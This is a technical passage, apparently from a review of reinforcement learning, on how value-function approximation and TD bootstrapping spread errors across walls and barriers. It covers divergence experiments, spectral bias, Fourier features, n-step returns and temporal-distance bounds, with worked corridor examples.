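Boyan and Moore (1994), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the problem arises in very simple tasks. They ran fitted value iteration with several approximators on tasks with two-dimensional states. The values represent costs, so lower is better. In the easiest task, the agent moves around an empty unit square in steps of length 0.05, each costing 0.5, until it reaches the upper-right corner. The true cost from any point is 20 − 10x − 10y, which even a plane can represent.

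Linear regression on 256 sampled states took more than 500 rounds to reach a correct policy. Quadratic regression always fitted the targets more closely, but it diverged because of errors that began in the early rounds. After m rounds, the targets include the cost of only m steps, so early on they are flat over most of the square and fall towards 0 near the goal. A quadratic surface that bends down at the goal and stays flat in the middle must also dip at the opposite corner. The next backup selects moves into this dip because the estimated cost there is low, which lowers the estimates around it further. The error grows from round to round, and the resulting policy leads away from the goal.

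Boyan and Moore also tested a neural network and locally weighted regression, which fits a separate regression around each point and gives nearby samples more weight. Locally weighted regression is not an averager because it fits slopes and can therefore extrapolate. "Lucky" in the table means the final policy was optimal although the values in earlier rounds were inaccurate.

| Task | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Locally weighted regression | Neural network |
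|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | lucky | diverged | converged | lucky |
| Square with puddles | not reported | not reported | diverged | diverged |
| Car on a hill | not reported | not reported | converged | diverged |

The puddles are two oval regions where each step incurs a penalty. Locally weighted regression can fit the true values of this task almost perfectly, but the iteration still diverged, as it does in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, where the approximator can also represent the true values.

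In the car task, a weak engine has to get a car up a hill. Above a certain speed, the car can drive straight to the goal. Just below it, the car must first roll back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. This threshold is a barrier because two states with the same position and almost the same speed can have very different values on either side of it.

Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, starts with the goal states and adds other states only after a simulated run confirms that the current policy reaches the goal at about the estimated cost. It found near-optimal policies for every combination in the table. In the car task, however, it avoided divergence by never adding 50 of the 256 sampled states, all near the barrier, where the value function jumps.

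### Sutton's reply

Sutton (1995), in a reply also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, obtained good policies on all three tasks and also succeeded on a harder one, the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself up. His agent used tile coding, with five tilings of 5 × 5 tiles for the puddles and ten tilings of 9 × 9 for the car. It learned with sarsa and updated the states it passed through on complete runs to the goal, whereas Boyan and Moore had used a known model of the task to apply backups to a fixed sample of states.

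Sutton therefore changed two things at once, using sparse, local features and updating along actual trajectories, and his experiments do not separate their effects. Boyan and Moore's results suggest that local features alone are not enough, since locally weighted regression is also local and diverged in the puddle task. Updates along real trajectories may also help on their own. If the agent underestimates the penalties in a region, it goes there, receives the actual penalties and corrects its estimate. Training on a fixed sample does not correct errors this way.

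Sutton also argued against replacing bootstrapping with simulated runs to the goal. He varied λ, which moves the targets from one-step TD at 0 to full Monte Carlo returns at 1. In the two tasks shared with Boyan and Moore and in two others, performance was worst at λ = 1 and best at an intermediate value. This is evidence that bootstrapping helps despite approximation, but none of the four tasks contains the kind of wall that makes Greydanus and Olah's TD estimates so inaccurate. In the puddle task, the agent can cross the puddle, and the penalty rises steadily from 0 at the edge towards the middle, without a jump. The car task does have a barrier, but Sutton measured the number of steps to the goal there, not the accuracy of the values on either side.

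The reply shows that divergence can be avoided on these tasks, but does not guarantee this for others. In Gordon's later counterexample, sarsa oscillates forever with features even simpler than tiles. Tile coding does not remove leakage either. With 5 × 5 tiles on a unit square, each tile is about 0.2 wide, so two points on opposite sides of a thin wall share nearly all their tiles.

### Spectral bias

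Later updates on the other side of the wall can correct the leakage from one update. How long this takes depends on the same similarity term. Suppose the wide network trains on only the two cells of the second column, with their true values of 0.900 above the wall and 0.150 below as targets. Both estimates start at 0, and the similarity between the cells is 0.958, on a scale where a cell's similarity to itself is 1. Each step updates both cells. The error in the average of the two estimates shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.958. The error in their difference shrinks 46 times more slowly, at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.958.

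With a step size of 0.5, the average of the two estimates is almost exactly right after ten steps. But the estimates themselves are still 0.597 and 0.453, so the lower cell's estimate is three times its true value. The difference between them takes 108 steps to come within 10% of its true value. With the tile-coding similarity of 0.5, the lower cell's estimate is 0.171 after ten steps. This example has no bootstrapping and every target is correct, so the leakage comes only from stopping early.

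The same effect over many states is called *spectral bias*, meaning that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function, which vary slowly across the inputs, much faster than the high-frequency parts, which vary quickly. Yang and colleagues split the error into patterns, each of which shrinks at its own rate under the network's kernel. After time t, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of a pattern remains, where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the kernel responds to the pattern. For ordinary ReLU networks, λ falls rapidly as frequency rises. *Spectral methods* (2026), a review, cautions that the kernel explains the bias only for certain kinds of network. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) give another explanation, from 2019 work by Rahaman and colleagues, that only a small share of a network's possible parameter settings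 produces high frequencies. A jump in value at a wall contains high frequencies, so a network fits it late.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this matters for values on a small task whose state is a number between 0 and 1. The reward equals the state, and each of two actions sets the next state as a jagged function of the current one, with ten kinks. The resulting value function is very uneven because each Bellman backup applies the jagged function again. A network with four layers of 400 units fitted it poorly after 400 passes through the data. The fit was also poor when the network trained directly on the true values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. Increasing the depth to 12 layers did not help, but training for 2,000 passes did.

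### Fourier features

To fix this problem, Yang and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with Fourier features, which are sine waves of the form sin(w · x + b). The weights w start at random, and their typical size, called the bandwidth, sets how quickly the waves oscillate across the inputs. A larger bandwidth makes the kernel narrower, so updates spread less far. With these features, the same four-layer network fitted the small task after 400 passes.

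They then tested the change on eight simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The Fourier networks learned faster than ordinary ones on the complex tasks and matched them on simpler ones. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, they reached the same performance with a sixth as many updates. Without a target network, the slowly updated copy that normally supplies the bootstrapped targets, ordinary networks failed on every task, while Fourier networks lost only a little performance on seven of the eight.

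Fourier features let a network fit a jump in value at a wall sooner if the agent has data from both sides. But at the start of training, the similarity between two states still depends on Euclidean distance, so at any bandwidth, a cell beside the wall is as similar to the cell across it as to the next cell in its row.

Li and Pathak reported similar gains in 2021 but attributed them to low frequencies, which they thought stopped networks from fitting noise in the targets. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) compared the two designs in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*. Both designs ended training with similar high frequencies regardless of their initial frequency, unless it was very high. This favours Yang and colleagues' explanation.

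The high frequencies also made the networks more sensitive to noise. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues added moderate noise to the inputs of trained agents, Fourier networks did no better than ReLU networks and sometimes worse. On the four-legged running task, the Fourier network did better when there was little noise, but with moderate noise its return late in training was about 250, compared with about 400 for the ReLU network. On average, the noise shifted the Fourier features more than five times as far as the ReLU features. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the damage, but ReLU networks with the same penalty were still at least as good on all eight tasks. The extra sensitivity applies to every small change in the input, whether or not it crosses a barrier.

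*Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that Fourier features made networks that copy demonstrated behaviour more sensitive to fine geometric detail, even before training. These networks choose actions rather than estimate values, so the finding supports the explanation of how Fourier features work, but not the claim that they improve value learning.

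### The opposite error: sharing too little

A network can also share too little between states. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, begin by separating two meanings of "smooth". A value function is smooth over observations if similar inputs have similar values. It is smooth over the dynamics if each state's value is close to the expected value of the next state, which they measure by adding up the differences:

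Σₛ |V(s) − E(V(s′))|

Lyle and colleagues expect similarity between inputs to match closeness in the dynamics in most tasks. Their exception is a door between two levels of a video game, where the screens before and after the door look different but are one step apart. A wall is the reverse case, because states on either side of it can have similar inputs but be many steps apart.

This distinction matters because TD learning and neural networks favour different parts of the value function. Lyle and colleagues first analysed TD learning with values stored in a table. They split the error into patterns over the states. Replacing each state's entry in a pattern with the average over its next states multiplies the whole pattern by a number λ. For λ = 1, the pattern is constant along the agent's path, and for λ = −1 it flips sign at each step. Under TD learning, a pattern shrinks as e^(−(1 − γλ)t).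 At γ = 0.9, the constant pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and the flipping pattern at 1.9, so TD learning removes the rough error 19 times faster. Monte Carlo estimation removes both at the same rate.

A network is therefore trained on targets whose rough parts settle first, although it is biased towards smooth functions. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting rough targets early in training leads the network to parameters where updating one state barely affects others. The network then behaves more like a lookup table and generalises poorly to new observations.

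To measure this, they sampled transitions from a trained agent, made one trial update on each, and recorded how each update changed the values at all the sampled states. The rank of the resulting matrix, ignoring small components, shows how independently the values at different states change. A table gives the highest possible rank, and a model with one parameter gives a rank of 1. On Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank rose markedly within the first five million frames, but without rewards it stayed low. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, a critic trained only on TD errors had a higher rank than the policy networks, at least early in training.

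Both errors appeared in one task in a smaller experiment by Lyle and colleagues, who arranged 50 states in a circle and placed a reward at state 25. They updated only the first 40 states, using a Gaussian kernel. With a narrow kernel, the model fitted those 40 well but predicted 0 for the other ten. With a very wide kernel and γ = 0.99, TD learning diverged, while Monte Carlo estimation stayed stable and generalised better to the ten untrained states.

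The proposed remedy is distillation, in which a new network is trained to copy the finished one and so is never trained on the rough early targets. On Atari games, the copies' actions were more consistent when noise changed the input. On ProcGen, when the policy was copied, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels stayed the same or shrank, and scores on new levels clearly improved in several games.

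TD-trained networks may still be prone to leakage despite these results. A high rank shows that the values of many states change independently, but it does not identify which states' values still change together. Those states could be neighbours along a path or lie on opposite sides of a wall.

Too much sharing between states can also cause poor generalisation. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained critics of different widths on simulated robot tasks and measured TD errors on transitions held out from training. In small critics, using more transitions per update lowered the training error but often raised the held-out error. In large critics, both errors fell unless the number of transitions became excessive. Fu and colleagues suggest that a small network has to use the same features for different states, so fitting the targets for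 some states worsens the estimates for others.

To find the source of the errors, Fu and colleagues trained a second critic only to copy the targets of the first. The second critic had high held-out errors when the first was small, even if the second was large, but a small second critic did well when the first was large. The errors therefore came mainly from the targets. Fu and colleagues did not measure how far updates spread between states, so their account of shared features remains a hypothesis. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reproduced the finding that larger updates do harm.

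The results need not conflict with those of Lyle and colleagues. Large rewards and rough targets can lead a network to treat states separately, while a network that is too small cannot avoid interference between them. Lyle and colleagues suggest using larger networks to reduce harmful interference.

Several recent methods try to reduce how much an update for one state changes the outputs for others. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) study churn, the change that an update causes in a network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes their method for reducing churn as suppressing the similarity between different inputs in the neural tangent kernel. It groups this method with others that preserve the kernel's rank so that the network can keep learning as its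 targets change.

Such a penalty, like a narrower kernel, does not by itself distinguish leakage from useful generalisation. In the wide network from the corridor example, the updated cell is almost as similar to the cell across the wall (0.958) as to the next cell in its row (0.964).

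## Bootstrapping: how errors at a barrier spread

How far an error at the wall spreads depends on the learning targets. With Monte Carlo estimation, the error largely stays near the wall, because no target depends on an estimate. With TD learning, the wrong estimate becomes part of the targets for the states that lead to it, and the estimates for those states then become part of other targets.

### One walk, two kinds of target

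The corridor shows how much this adds. Suppose the agent always walks the long way round to the goal, so it never chooses an action and cannot exploit a wrong estimate. Number the cells by their distance d from the goal in steps, from 0 at the goal to 19 at the lower-left cell. The cell across the wall from cell d is then cell 19 − d. The averager is the same as before:

V(d) = 0.9 x(d) + 0.1 x(19 − d)

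Here x(d) is the target at cell d, and the goal's value and target stay at 1. The two methods differ only in their targets for the other cells:

Monte Carlo: x(d) = 0.9^d

TD: x(d) = 0.9 V(d − 1)

The Monte Carlo targets are the true values, so one round of averaging gives the final estimates. The TD targets depend on the estimates, which gives a set of linear equations to solve. These are the results for the lower row:

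| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.135 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.185 | 0.206 | 0.229 | 0.254 | 0.282 | 0.314 | 0.349 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.251 | 0.265 | 0.282 | 0.302 | 0.325 | 0.353 |
| TD | 0.349 | 0.307 | 0.268 | 0.239 | 0.217 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.203 | 0.216 |

In the lower-left cell, the Monte Carlo estimate is too high by 0.086 and the TD estimate by 0.214. The averager adds a tenth of the goal's value in both cases. But under TD the cell's own target is also too high, at 0.277 instead of 0.135, because it comes from the next cell on the route, whose estimate is also raised by averaging with the upper row.

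The Monte Carlo estimates still rise towards the opening in every column. The TD estimates are lowest in column 8 and rise towards the dead end over the seven columns to its left. If the agent now acted greedily on the Monte Carlo values, it would go round the wall from every cell. With the TD values, it would go into the dead end from any of the first seven lower cells.

TD also makes large errors where averaging alone causes almost none. The two cells at the opening have nearly equal true values, so averaging them changes the lower cell's value by only 0.004. Yet its TD estimate is 0.216 instead of 0.349. Averaging the upper cells nearer the goal with the low-valued cells beneath them reduces their estimates, and bootstrapping passes this reduction back along the route. Over the 19 cells other than the goal, the average error is 0.040 for Monte Carlo and 0.120 for TD.

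### Neural networks in walled maps

*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* makes the same comparison with a small neural network in continuous two-dimensional maps of 400 by 300 units. The agent's state is its pair of coordinates. At every step it moves 20 units in a random direction, but it cannot cross walls. Circular zones with a radius of 10 give a reward of 30, and the discount factor is 0.99.

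One map is an S-shaped corridor with two reward zones. Another has two unconnected rooms, with a reward zone only in the lower one. A third is U-shaped. The training data for each map are 100 random walks of up to 2,000 steps from random starting points. The network takes the two coordinates as input and has hidden layers of at most 30 units. The true value at each point of a grid is the average return of 1,000 simulated walks from that point. The researchers repeated each configuration with 20 random seeds.

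The errors form narrow strips beside the walls with Monte Carlo targets, but reach much further with TD targets. In the S-shaped map, the middle stretch of corridor should have values near zero, but TD overestimates them because value leaks in through the walls on both sides. In the two-room map, TD overestimates the upper room even though every walk there has a return of exactly 0. It also seems to underestimate the rewarded room, which suggests that low values leak in the other direction, as they do in the corridor.

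The two-room result is the clearest evidence of leakage. No route connects the rooms, so the upper room's positive values cannot come from any experience of reaching the reward. They must come from the network's generalisation across the wall. The policy is also fixed and generates its own training data, so the errors cannot come from learning about one policy with data from another.

### How far an error travels

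The same study derives the spread exactly for a chain of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with state 0 against the wall. From state 0, the agent always moves to state 1. From any other state, it moves one state further from the wall with probability p and one state closer with probability q = 1 − p. Since p is below one half, it keeps drifting back to the wall. There are no rewards, so every true value is 0. The approximator can fit any value except at state 0, where its estimate is stuck at some positive number a. This fixed error stands in for the leak from a rewarded region on the other side.

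Monte Carlo estimation gives every other state its correct value of 0, because all the returns are 0. TD learning stops changing only when each estimate equals the discounted average of its neighbours:

v(s) = γ(p v(s + 1) + q v(s − 1))

Trying a solution of the form v(s) = r^s turns this into a quadratic equation,

pγr² − r + qγ = 0

with two positive roots. The larger root is above 1, so the corresponding values would grow without limit along the chain. TD learning cannot reach them from bounded starting estimates, because each update keeps the estimates within their original bounds. That leaves the smaller root:

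v(s) = a r^s, where r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / 2pγ

The error therefore shrinks by a constant factor with each state. If p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, r is about 0.73 and the error halves in a little over two states. At γ = 0.99, r is about 0.96 and the error takes 15 states to halve. As γ approaches 1, the estimates approach a at every state.

The factor r is the average discount γ^T over the time T that the agent takes to get one state closer to the wall. TD learning therefore gives each state the value it would have if the agent received a reward of a on reaching the wall and the episode ended there. This means a leak spreads exactly as far as a real reward in the same place would. A high discount factor, which the agent needs to find distant rewards, makes the leak spread further.

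### What TD learning minimises

For some policies, this spread follows from the quantity that TD learning minimises. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that the average TD step reduces a weighted sum of two kinds of error. Let e(s) be the estimate at state s minus the true value, μ(s) the share of time that the agent spends in s, and P(s, s′) the probability that it moves from s to s′. The sum is

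(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) e(s)² + γ × ½ Σ μ(s) P(s, s′) (e(s′) − e(s))²

The first part is the mean squared error, which is all that Monte Carlo estimation minimises. The second part, the squared Dirichlet norm, measures how much the error changes from one state to the next, so it is zero if all the estimates are wrong by the same amount. At γ = 0.99, the second part has 99 times the weight of the first.

The second part counts only moves that the agent makes, so it does not compare states on opposite sides of a wall or spread value across it. But once the approximator has introduced an error beside the wall, the sum is smaller if the error fades gradually into the room than if it stops abruptly.

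In the chain with p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, confining the error to state 0, at the wall, gives a sum of 0.167a². Making every state in the room wrong by a is far better by this measure, with a sum of only 0.010a², because the second part of the sum is then zero. The TD solution, whose error fades slowly, has the minimum of 0.009a².

The theorem covers neural networks as well as linear models, but it requires a reversible policy. This means that, over a long run, the agent moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s:

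μ(s) P(s, s′) = μ(s′) P(s′, s)

The condition matters because a TD step ignores part of the gradient. It adjusts the estimate at the current state and treats the next state's estimate as fixed, although both depend on the same parameters. If every move has an equally frequent reverse move, the reverse moves supply the missing part.

The random walks in the maps are reversible, or nearly so. Ollivier calls reversibility quite restrictive in general, and the corridor policy violates it because the agent only walks towards the goal. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, removed the condition for linear models. They showed that the average TD step makes the same progress towards the minimum of a similar two-part sum as a gradient step would, though it may also move sideways. Their sum measures the distance from the solution that TD eventually reaches,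 not from the true values, so it explains why TD converges but not how accurate that solution is. The corridor calculation shows that leakage can also spread under a non-reversible policy.

### Bounds that permit leakage

Earlier theory already allowed for a large gap between TD and Monte Carlo. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied TD(λ), which is TD learning with the parameter λ that Sutton varied. They proved that it converges with a linear model if the agent updates states as it passes through them. The error of the result is at most

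(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

times the error of the best approximation that the model can represent. Errors here are root mean squares, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. At λ = 1 the factor is 1, so Monte Carlo estimation finds the best approximation. For one-step TD, where λ = 0, it is 100 at γ = 0.99.

A footnote in the longer version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives a tighter factor:

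(1 − λγ) / √((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ))

For one-step TD this equals 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7 at γ = 0.99. The chain has an exact solution, so its actual factor can be compared with both bounds. These are the figures for p = 0.4:

| Discount factor | Error ten states from the wall | Actual factor | Tighter bound | Original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05a | 1.55 | 2.29 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.64a | 2.21 | 7.09 | 100 |

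The bounds hold, but they do not show that leakage must occur. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* demonstrates this by replacing the chain's moves with an update that multiplies each state's own estimate by γ, as if the agent never left the state. The same bound applies, since its proof requires only that an update shrink differences between value functions by a factor of γ, and this one does. Yet the error stays at state 0, because no state takes its target from another. The proof does not use information about which states bootstrap from which, and leakage depends on that.

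### Separating the corridors

If leakage begins because the inputs on the two sides of a wall are similar, making them different should prevent it. The same researchers tested this by splitting their network in two. The lower layers form an embedding that turns the coordinates into two new numbers, and the upper layers estimate the value from those numbers. The researchers trained the embedding first, froze it, and then trained the upper layers. The network had the same capacity in every test, so any improvement came from the new representation.

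The first embedding for the S-shaped map was designed by hand to separate the three stretches of corridor. With it, the TD values changed sharply at the walls, the leakage disappeared and the mean squared error fell greatly. Monte Carlo estimates also improved, but by less. This supports the explanation, but designing the embedding required knowing where the walls were.

They then trained two embeddings from the random walks alone, without rewards or a map. One came from a network that predicts how many steps separate two states. The researchers paired each state with a later one from the same walk, favouring short gaps. At γ = 0.99, half of these pairs are at most 69 steps apart. The network sorted the gaps into ranges, the last of which was for states very far apart. Pairs from different walks also went into this last range, although two walks can visit the same place. Even so, TD with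 this embedding generally had lower errors than TD with the raw coordinates, though the gain was smaller than with the hand-made embedding.

The other embedding used successor features, which here predict the discounted sum of the agent's future x and y coordinates. A wall stops an agent just above it from moving down and an agent just below it from moving up, so their average future positions differ even though their present positions are almost the same. This embedding also reduced the TD error significantly.

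The researchers warn against learning the successor features by TD. These features are value functions with the coordinates in place of the reward, so they also change sharply at a wall, and TD would spread the network's errors there in the same way. The researchers therefore learned them by Monte Carlo estimation and used TD only for the values. They did not claim that either method would work on high-dimensional inputs such as images, where an embedding might discard information that the value depends on.

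### Longer returns

Another remedy keeps the representation and bootstraps less often. An n-step return adds up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n V(s_n)

One-step TD is the case n = 1, and Monte Carlo estimation is the other extreme. In the corridor, five-step targets reduce the lower-left estimate from 0.349 to 0.232, and the values still rise towards the dead end, but only over the last two columns. Ten-step targets reduce the estimate to 0.220, about the same as with Monte Carlo, and put all the lower cells in the right order. The averager causes the remaining error, so longer returns cannot remove it.

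TD(λ) averages the n-step returns for all n, with weights proportional to λ^(n−1). In Liu and Olshevsky's two-part sum, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 at γ = 0.99 increases the weight on the size of the errors from 0.01 to about 0.09. The same change lowers the tighter bound from about 7 to 2.4. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say their bounds strongly suggest that a larger λ gives more accurate results, but they note that many experiments found faster learning with λ below 1.

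The main drawback of Monte Carlo estimation is its variance. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a task in which an agent chooses one of k paths at random. All the paths later join, and a single noisy reward with variance σ² follows. After n episodes, each path has about n/k visits, so a Monte Carlo estimate for a state on one path has variance of about kσ²/n. A TD estimate uses the estimated value of the state where the paths join, which all n episodes visited, so its variance is only σ²/n.

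Penedones and colleagues then made one of the states shortly before the junction impossible to fit correctly. TD spread the resulting error to all the paths that lead through that state, while Monte Carlo estimation did not. Monte Carlo was therefore more accurate with enough episodes, but TD was still better with few, because the noise in the Monte Carlo estimates was larger than the error that TD spread.

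Experiments on six maps with up to 100 random walks followed the same pattern. Monte Carlo was more accurate than TD on most maps when there were many walks and consistently worse when there were few. No single λ suited every task. TD(λ) with λ = 0.75 did well on the four maps most prone to leakage, but on four Atari games, where the input is an image, it was always the worst setting tested, and one-step TD did well with any amount of data.

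### Choosing the target state by state

Since the harm starts near walls, an agent could rely on observed returns there and bootstrap elsewhere. Penedones and colleagues' method, Adaptive TD, trains three networks on Monte Carlo returns and uses their disagreement to compute a 95% confidence interval for each state's value. It then trains another network by TD, replacing any target that falls outside its state's interval with the midpoint of that interval.

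Without information about where the walls were, the method selected TD for most states on the maps and the Monte Carlo midpoint for states next to the walls. It benefited from TD when there were few walks and stayed close to Monte Carlo when there were many. With many walks, it was far more accurate than TD on the maps with strong leakage.

The Monte Carlo networks also generalise across walls, so the true value of a state beside a wall may lie outside its interval. The method then forces the estimate towards a wrong value, and other states bootstrap from it. On the Atari games, Adaptive TD performed much like ordinary TD, and Penedones and colleagues suggest that the intervals there were too wide to reject many targets. They tested only the evaluation of fixed policies, so the results do not show whether the method helps an agent find a better policy.

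In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus and Olah suggest that λ could instead vary over time. Training could start near Monte Carlo, while the network still merges the wrong paths, and move towards TD as the network learns which states are really close. They report no test of this.

### Long horizons

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) finds that bootstrapping also accumulates errors in long tasks, even where no wall causes them. The researchers used a task that resembles a combination lock. Each state in a sequence has one correct action, which moves the agent forward, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the start. They trained Q-networks on sequences of 256 to 4,096 states with one-step and 64-step targets.

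The two methods had similar TD errors, meaning each network matched its own targets about equally well. But the one-step network's Q-values were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the end of the episode. Small TD errors are therefore no evidence that the values are right. The same is true in the corridor, where each TD target agrees perfectly with the estimate it came from. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped the one-step method little or not at all.

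Park and colleagues then trained agents on up to a billion recorded transitions from simulated robot tasks. On many tasks, replacing one-step targets with n-step targets substantially improved results without changing the network. Agents with networks up to 35 times larger still did not master the tasks. In the hardest maze, which a humanoid robot has to cross, a method that learns values without bootstrapping did much better than the one-step TD methods. This fits the leakage account, but the maze has both walls and very long routes, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

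Longer returns have another drawback when the agent learns from recorded behaviour. The rewards in an n-step return depend on the actions taken in the recording, so a good first action looks bad if poor ones followed it. The 2026 study *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* compared different numbers of steps on five tasks in the same humanoid maze, with a single reward at the goal. One-step TD never succeeded. Four-step targets succeeded in 38.4% of attempts, the best result for any number of steps tested, and 64-step targets in 6.1%.

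The study's own method keeps one-step targets and uses the longer recordings only as limits. A state's value under the best policy is at least the reward the agent collected from there plus the discounted value of the state it reached. The method penalises estimates that violate this inequality, which raises the earlier estimate or lowers the later one. With 64-step recordings, it succeeded in 75.7% of attempts. It also kept the Q-values within their possible range, whereas in 14 of 15 runs with one-step TD the average Q-value rose above zero and kept growing, even though no reward in the task was positive.

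In the corridor, these limits would correct only part of the leakage. A recorded walk from the lower-right cell reaches the goal in ten steps, so the cell's estimate must be at least 0.9^10, or 0.349, which is its true value. This removes the underestimate of 0.216. The overestimate in the lower-left cell is harder to detect, because leaked value that fades gradually along a path looks much like the approach to a real reward. The tightest limit on it comes from a three-step walk from column 4 to the dead end. Given column 4's estimate of 0.239, this limit allows the lower-left estimate to be as high as 0.239/0.9³, or 0.327, although the true value is 0.135.

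Far from the goal, even a small error that spreads across a barrier can put states in the wrong order. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that lose 1 point per step until they reach a chosen goal. If one state is d steps from the goal and another is one step closer, the closer state's value is higher by γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and d = 1,000, both values are close to −100 and differ by about 0.00004, so any larger error in the approximator can hide the difference.

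One solution is to treat k steps as a single transition with a single discount. This makes distant states easier to tell apart but blurs the differences between states near the goal. Dutenhefner and colleagues calculate that the best k is about −d ln γ, which is 10 in this example and grows in proportion to the distance. In their experiments, a larger k also worked better for more distant goals, so they trained one value function that takes k as an extra input and used several values of k together to train the policy. On maze and robot-arm tasks, this raised the average success rate by 7 percentage points over the best earlier method with a fixed k.

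## Which distance between states predicts a difference in value

Longer returns limit how far leaked value spreads, but the leak starts with the distance that decides which states share values. A distance is safe for sharing if values change slowly along it. The formal version of this requirement is Lipschitz continuity. A value function V is Lipschitz continuous with respect to a distance d if some constant L satisfies, for every pair of states s and t,

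|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ L × d(s, t)

If the agent copies the correct value of t to s, the error is therefore at most L times the distance between them. If it averages the correct values of several stored states, the error is at most L times their weighted average distance from s. With bootstrapping, the final error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times larger, as with any averager.

The constant L depends on both the distance and the values. In the corridor, the goal and the lower-left cell are one unit apart and differ in value by 0.865, so L is at least 0.865 under Euclidean distance. Neighbouring cells along the path differ in value by at most 0.1, so L is 0.1 if d counts steps. In a continuous space, halving the wall's thickness doubles the Euclidean L required for the same difference in value, and no finite L is large enough for an infinitely thin wall. In Lyle and colleagues' terms, the corridor's values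 are smooth over the dynamics but not over the observations.

### Travel time limits the difference in value

Counting steps works in any deterministic task without negative rewards. If the agent can get from state t to state s in m steps, it can always make that trip first, so under the best policy t is worth at least γ^m times as much as s. When s has the higher optimal value, this limits the difference:

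V*(s) − V*(t) ≤ (1 − γ^m) V*(s)

An agent that is still learning does not know which of the two values is higher, so it has to allow for the longer of the two trips between the states. If that trip takes D steps, then

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ (1 − γ^D) × the larger of the two values

For the goal and the lower-left cell, D is 19 and the bound is 1 − 0.9^19 = 0.865, which equals the actual difference. At γ = 0.99, the values of two states ten steps apart differ by at most 9.6% of the larger value.

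When moves have random outcomes, the trip takes a random number of steps N, and E(γ^N) replaces γ^m. This is at least γ^E(N), because γ^x is a convex function of x, so the bound still holds if D is an expected number of steps, but it can be too loose. Suppose a move reaches the better state with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the agent forever. The expected number of steps is infinite, so the bound puts no limit on the difference. But at γ = 0.9, E(γ^N) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the values differ by at most 19%.

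Negative rewards break the bound because the agent can lose reward on the way from one state to the other. Two states on either side of a toll gate are one step apart, but their values can differ by the whole toll. If no reward is below −c, adding c to every reward removes the negative ones. In a task that never ends, this raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the differences between values unchanged. The bound then holds with c/(1 − γ) added to the larger value. This version allows for a penalty of c at every step, even where there are no gates, so a distance that adds up the actual penalties along the route would be more precise.

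The argument also assumes that the agent would make the trip if doing so increased its return, so it applies only to optimal values. For example, a policy might take the agent round the corridor wall from the last three lower cells but left into the dead end from the first seven. The seventh and eighth cells are one step apart, but under this policy the eighth has a value of 0.282 and the seventh has a value of 0.

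### One-way moves

The trip from one state to another can be much shorter than the trip back. Suppose the corridor's wall is a ledge, so that the agent can drop from any upper cell to the cell below but cannot climb back. The agent can then get from the upper-left cell to the lower-left cell in one step, but the return trip still takes 19.

If the goal is at the upper left, the ledge changes none of the values, because dropping never shortens the route. The lower-left cell is still worth only 0.135. If the goal is at the lower left, the upper-left cell is worth 0.9. Whether the two cells can safely share a value depends on where the reward is, so a distance that does not use the reward has to allow for the worse case. Using the length of the longer trip between the cells does this, while using the shorter one would treat them as neighbours.

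A distance in the usual mathematical sense is the same in both directions. A quasimetric drops this condition but keeps the triangle inequality: the distance from s to u is at most the distance from s to t plus the distance from t to u. Directed temporal distance is a quasimetric, because the shortest trip from s to u cannot be longer than a trip through t.

Keeping both directions gives more information than taking the longer one. If the value of t is known, the trip from s to t gives a lower limit on the value of s, and the trip from t to s gives an upper limit:

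γ^(steps from s to t) × V*(t) ≤ V*(s) ≤ V*(t) / γ^(steps from t to s)

For the ledge with the goal at the upper left, the goal's value of 1 implies that the lower-left cell's value is between 0.135 and 1.11. The lower limit comes from the long walk up to the goal and equals the cell's actual value, while the upper limit, from the short drop down, is useless. An agent can estimate such distances from recorded transitions, and some neural networks are designed to represent quasimetrics.

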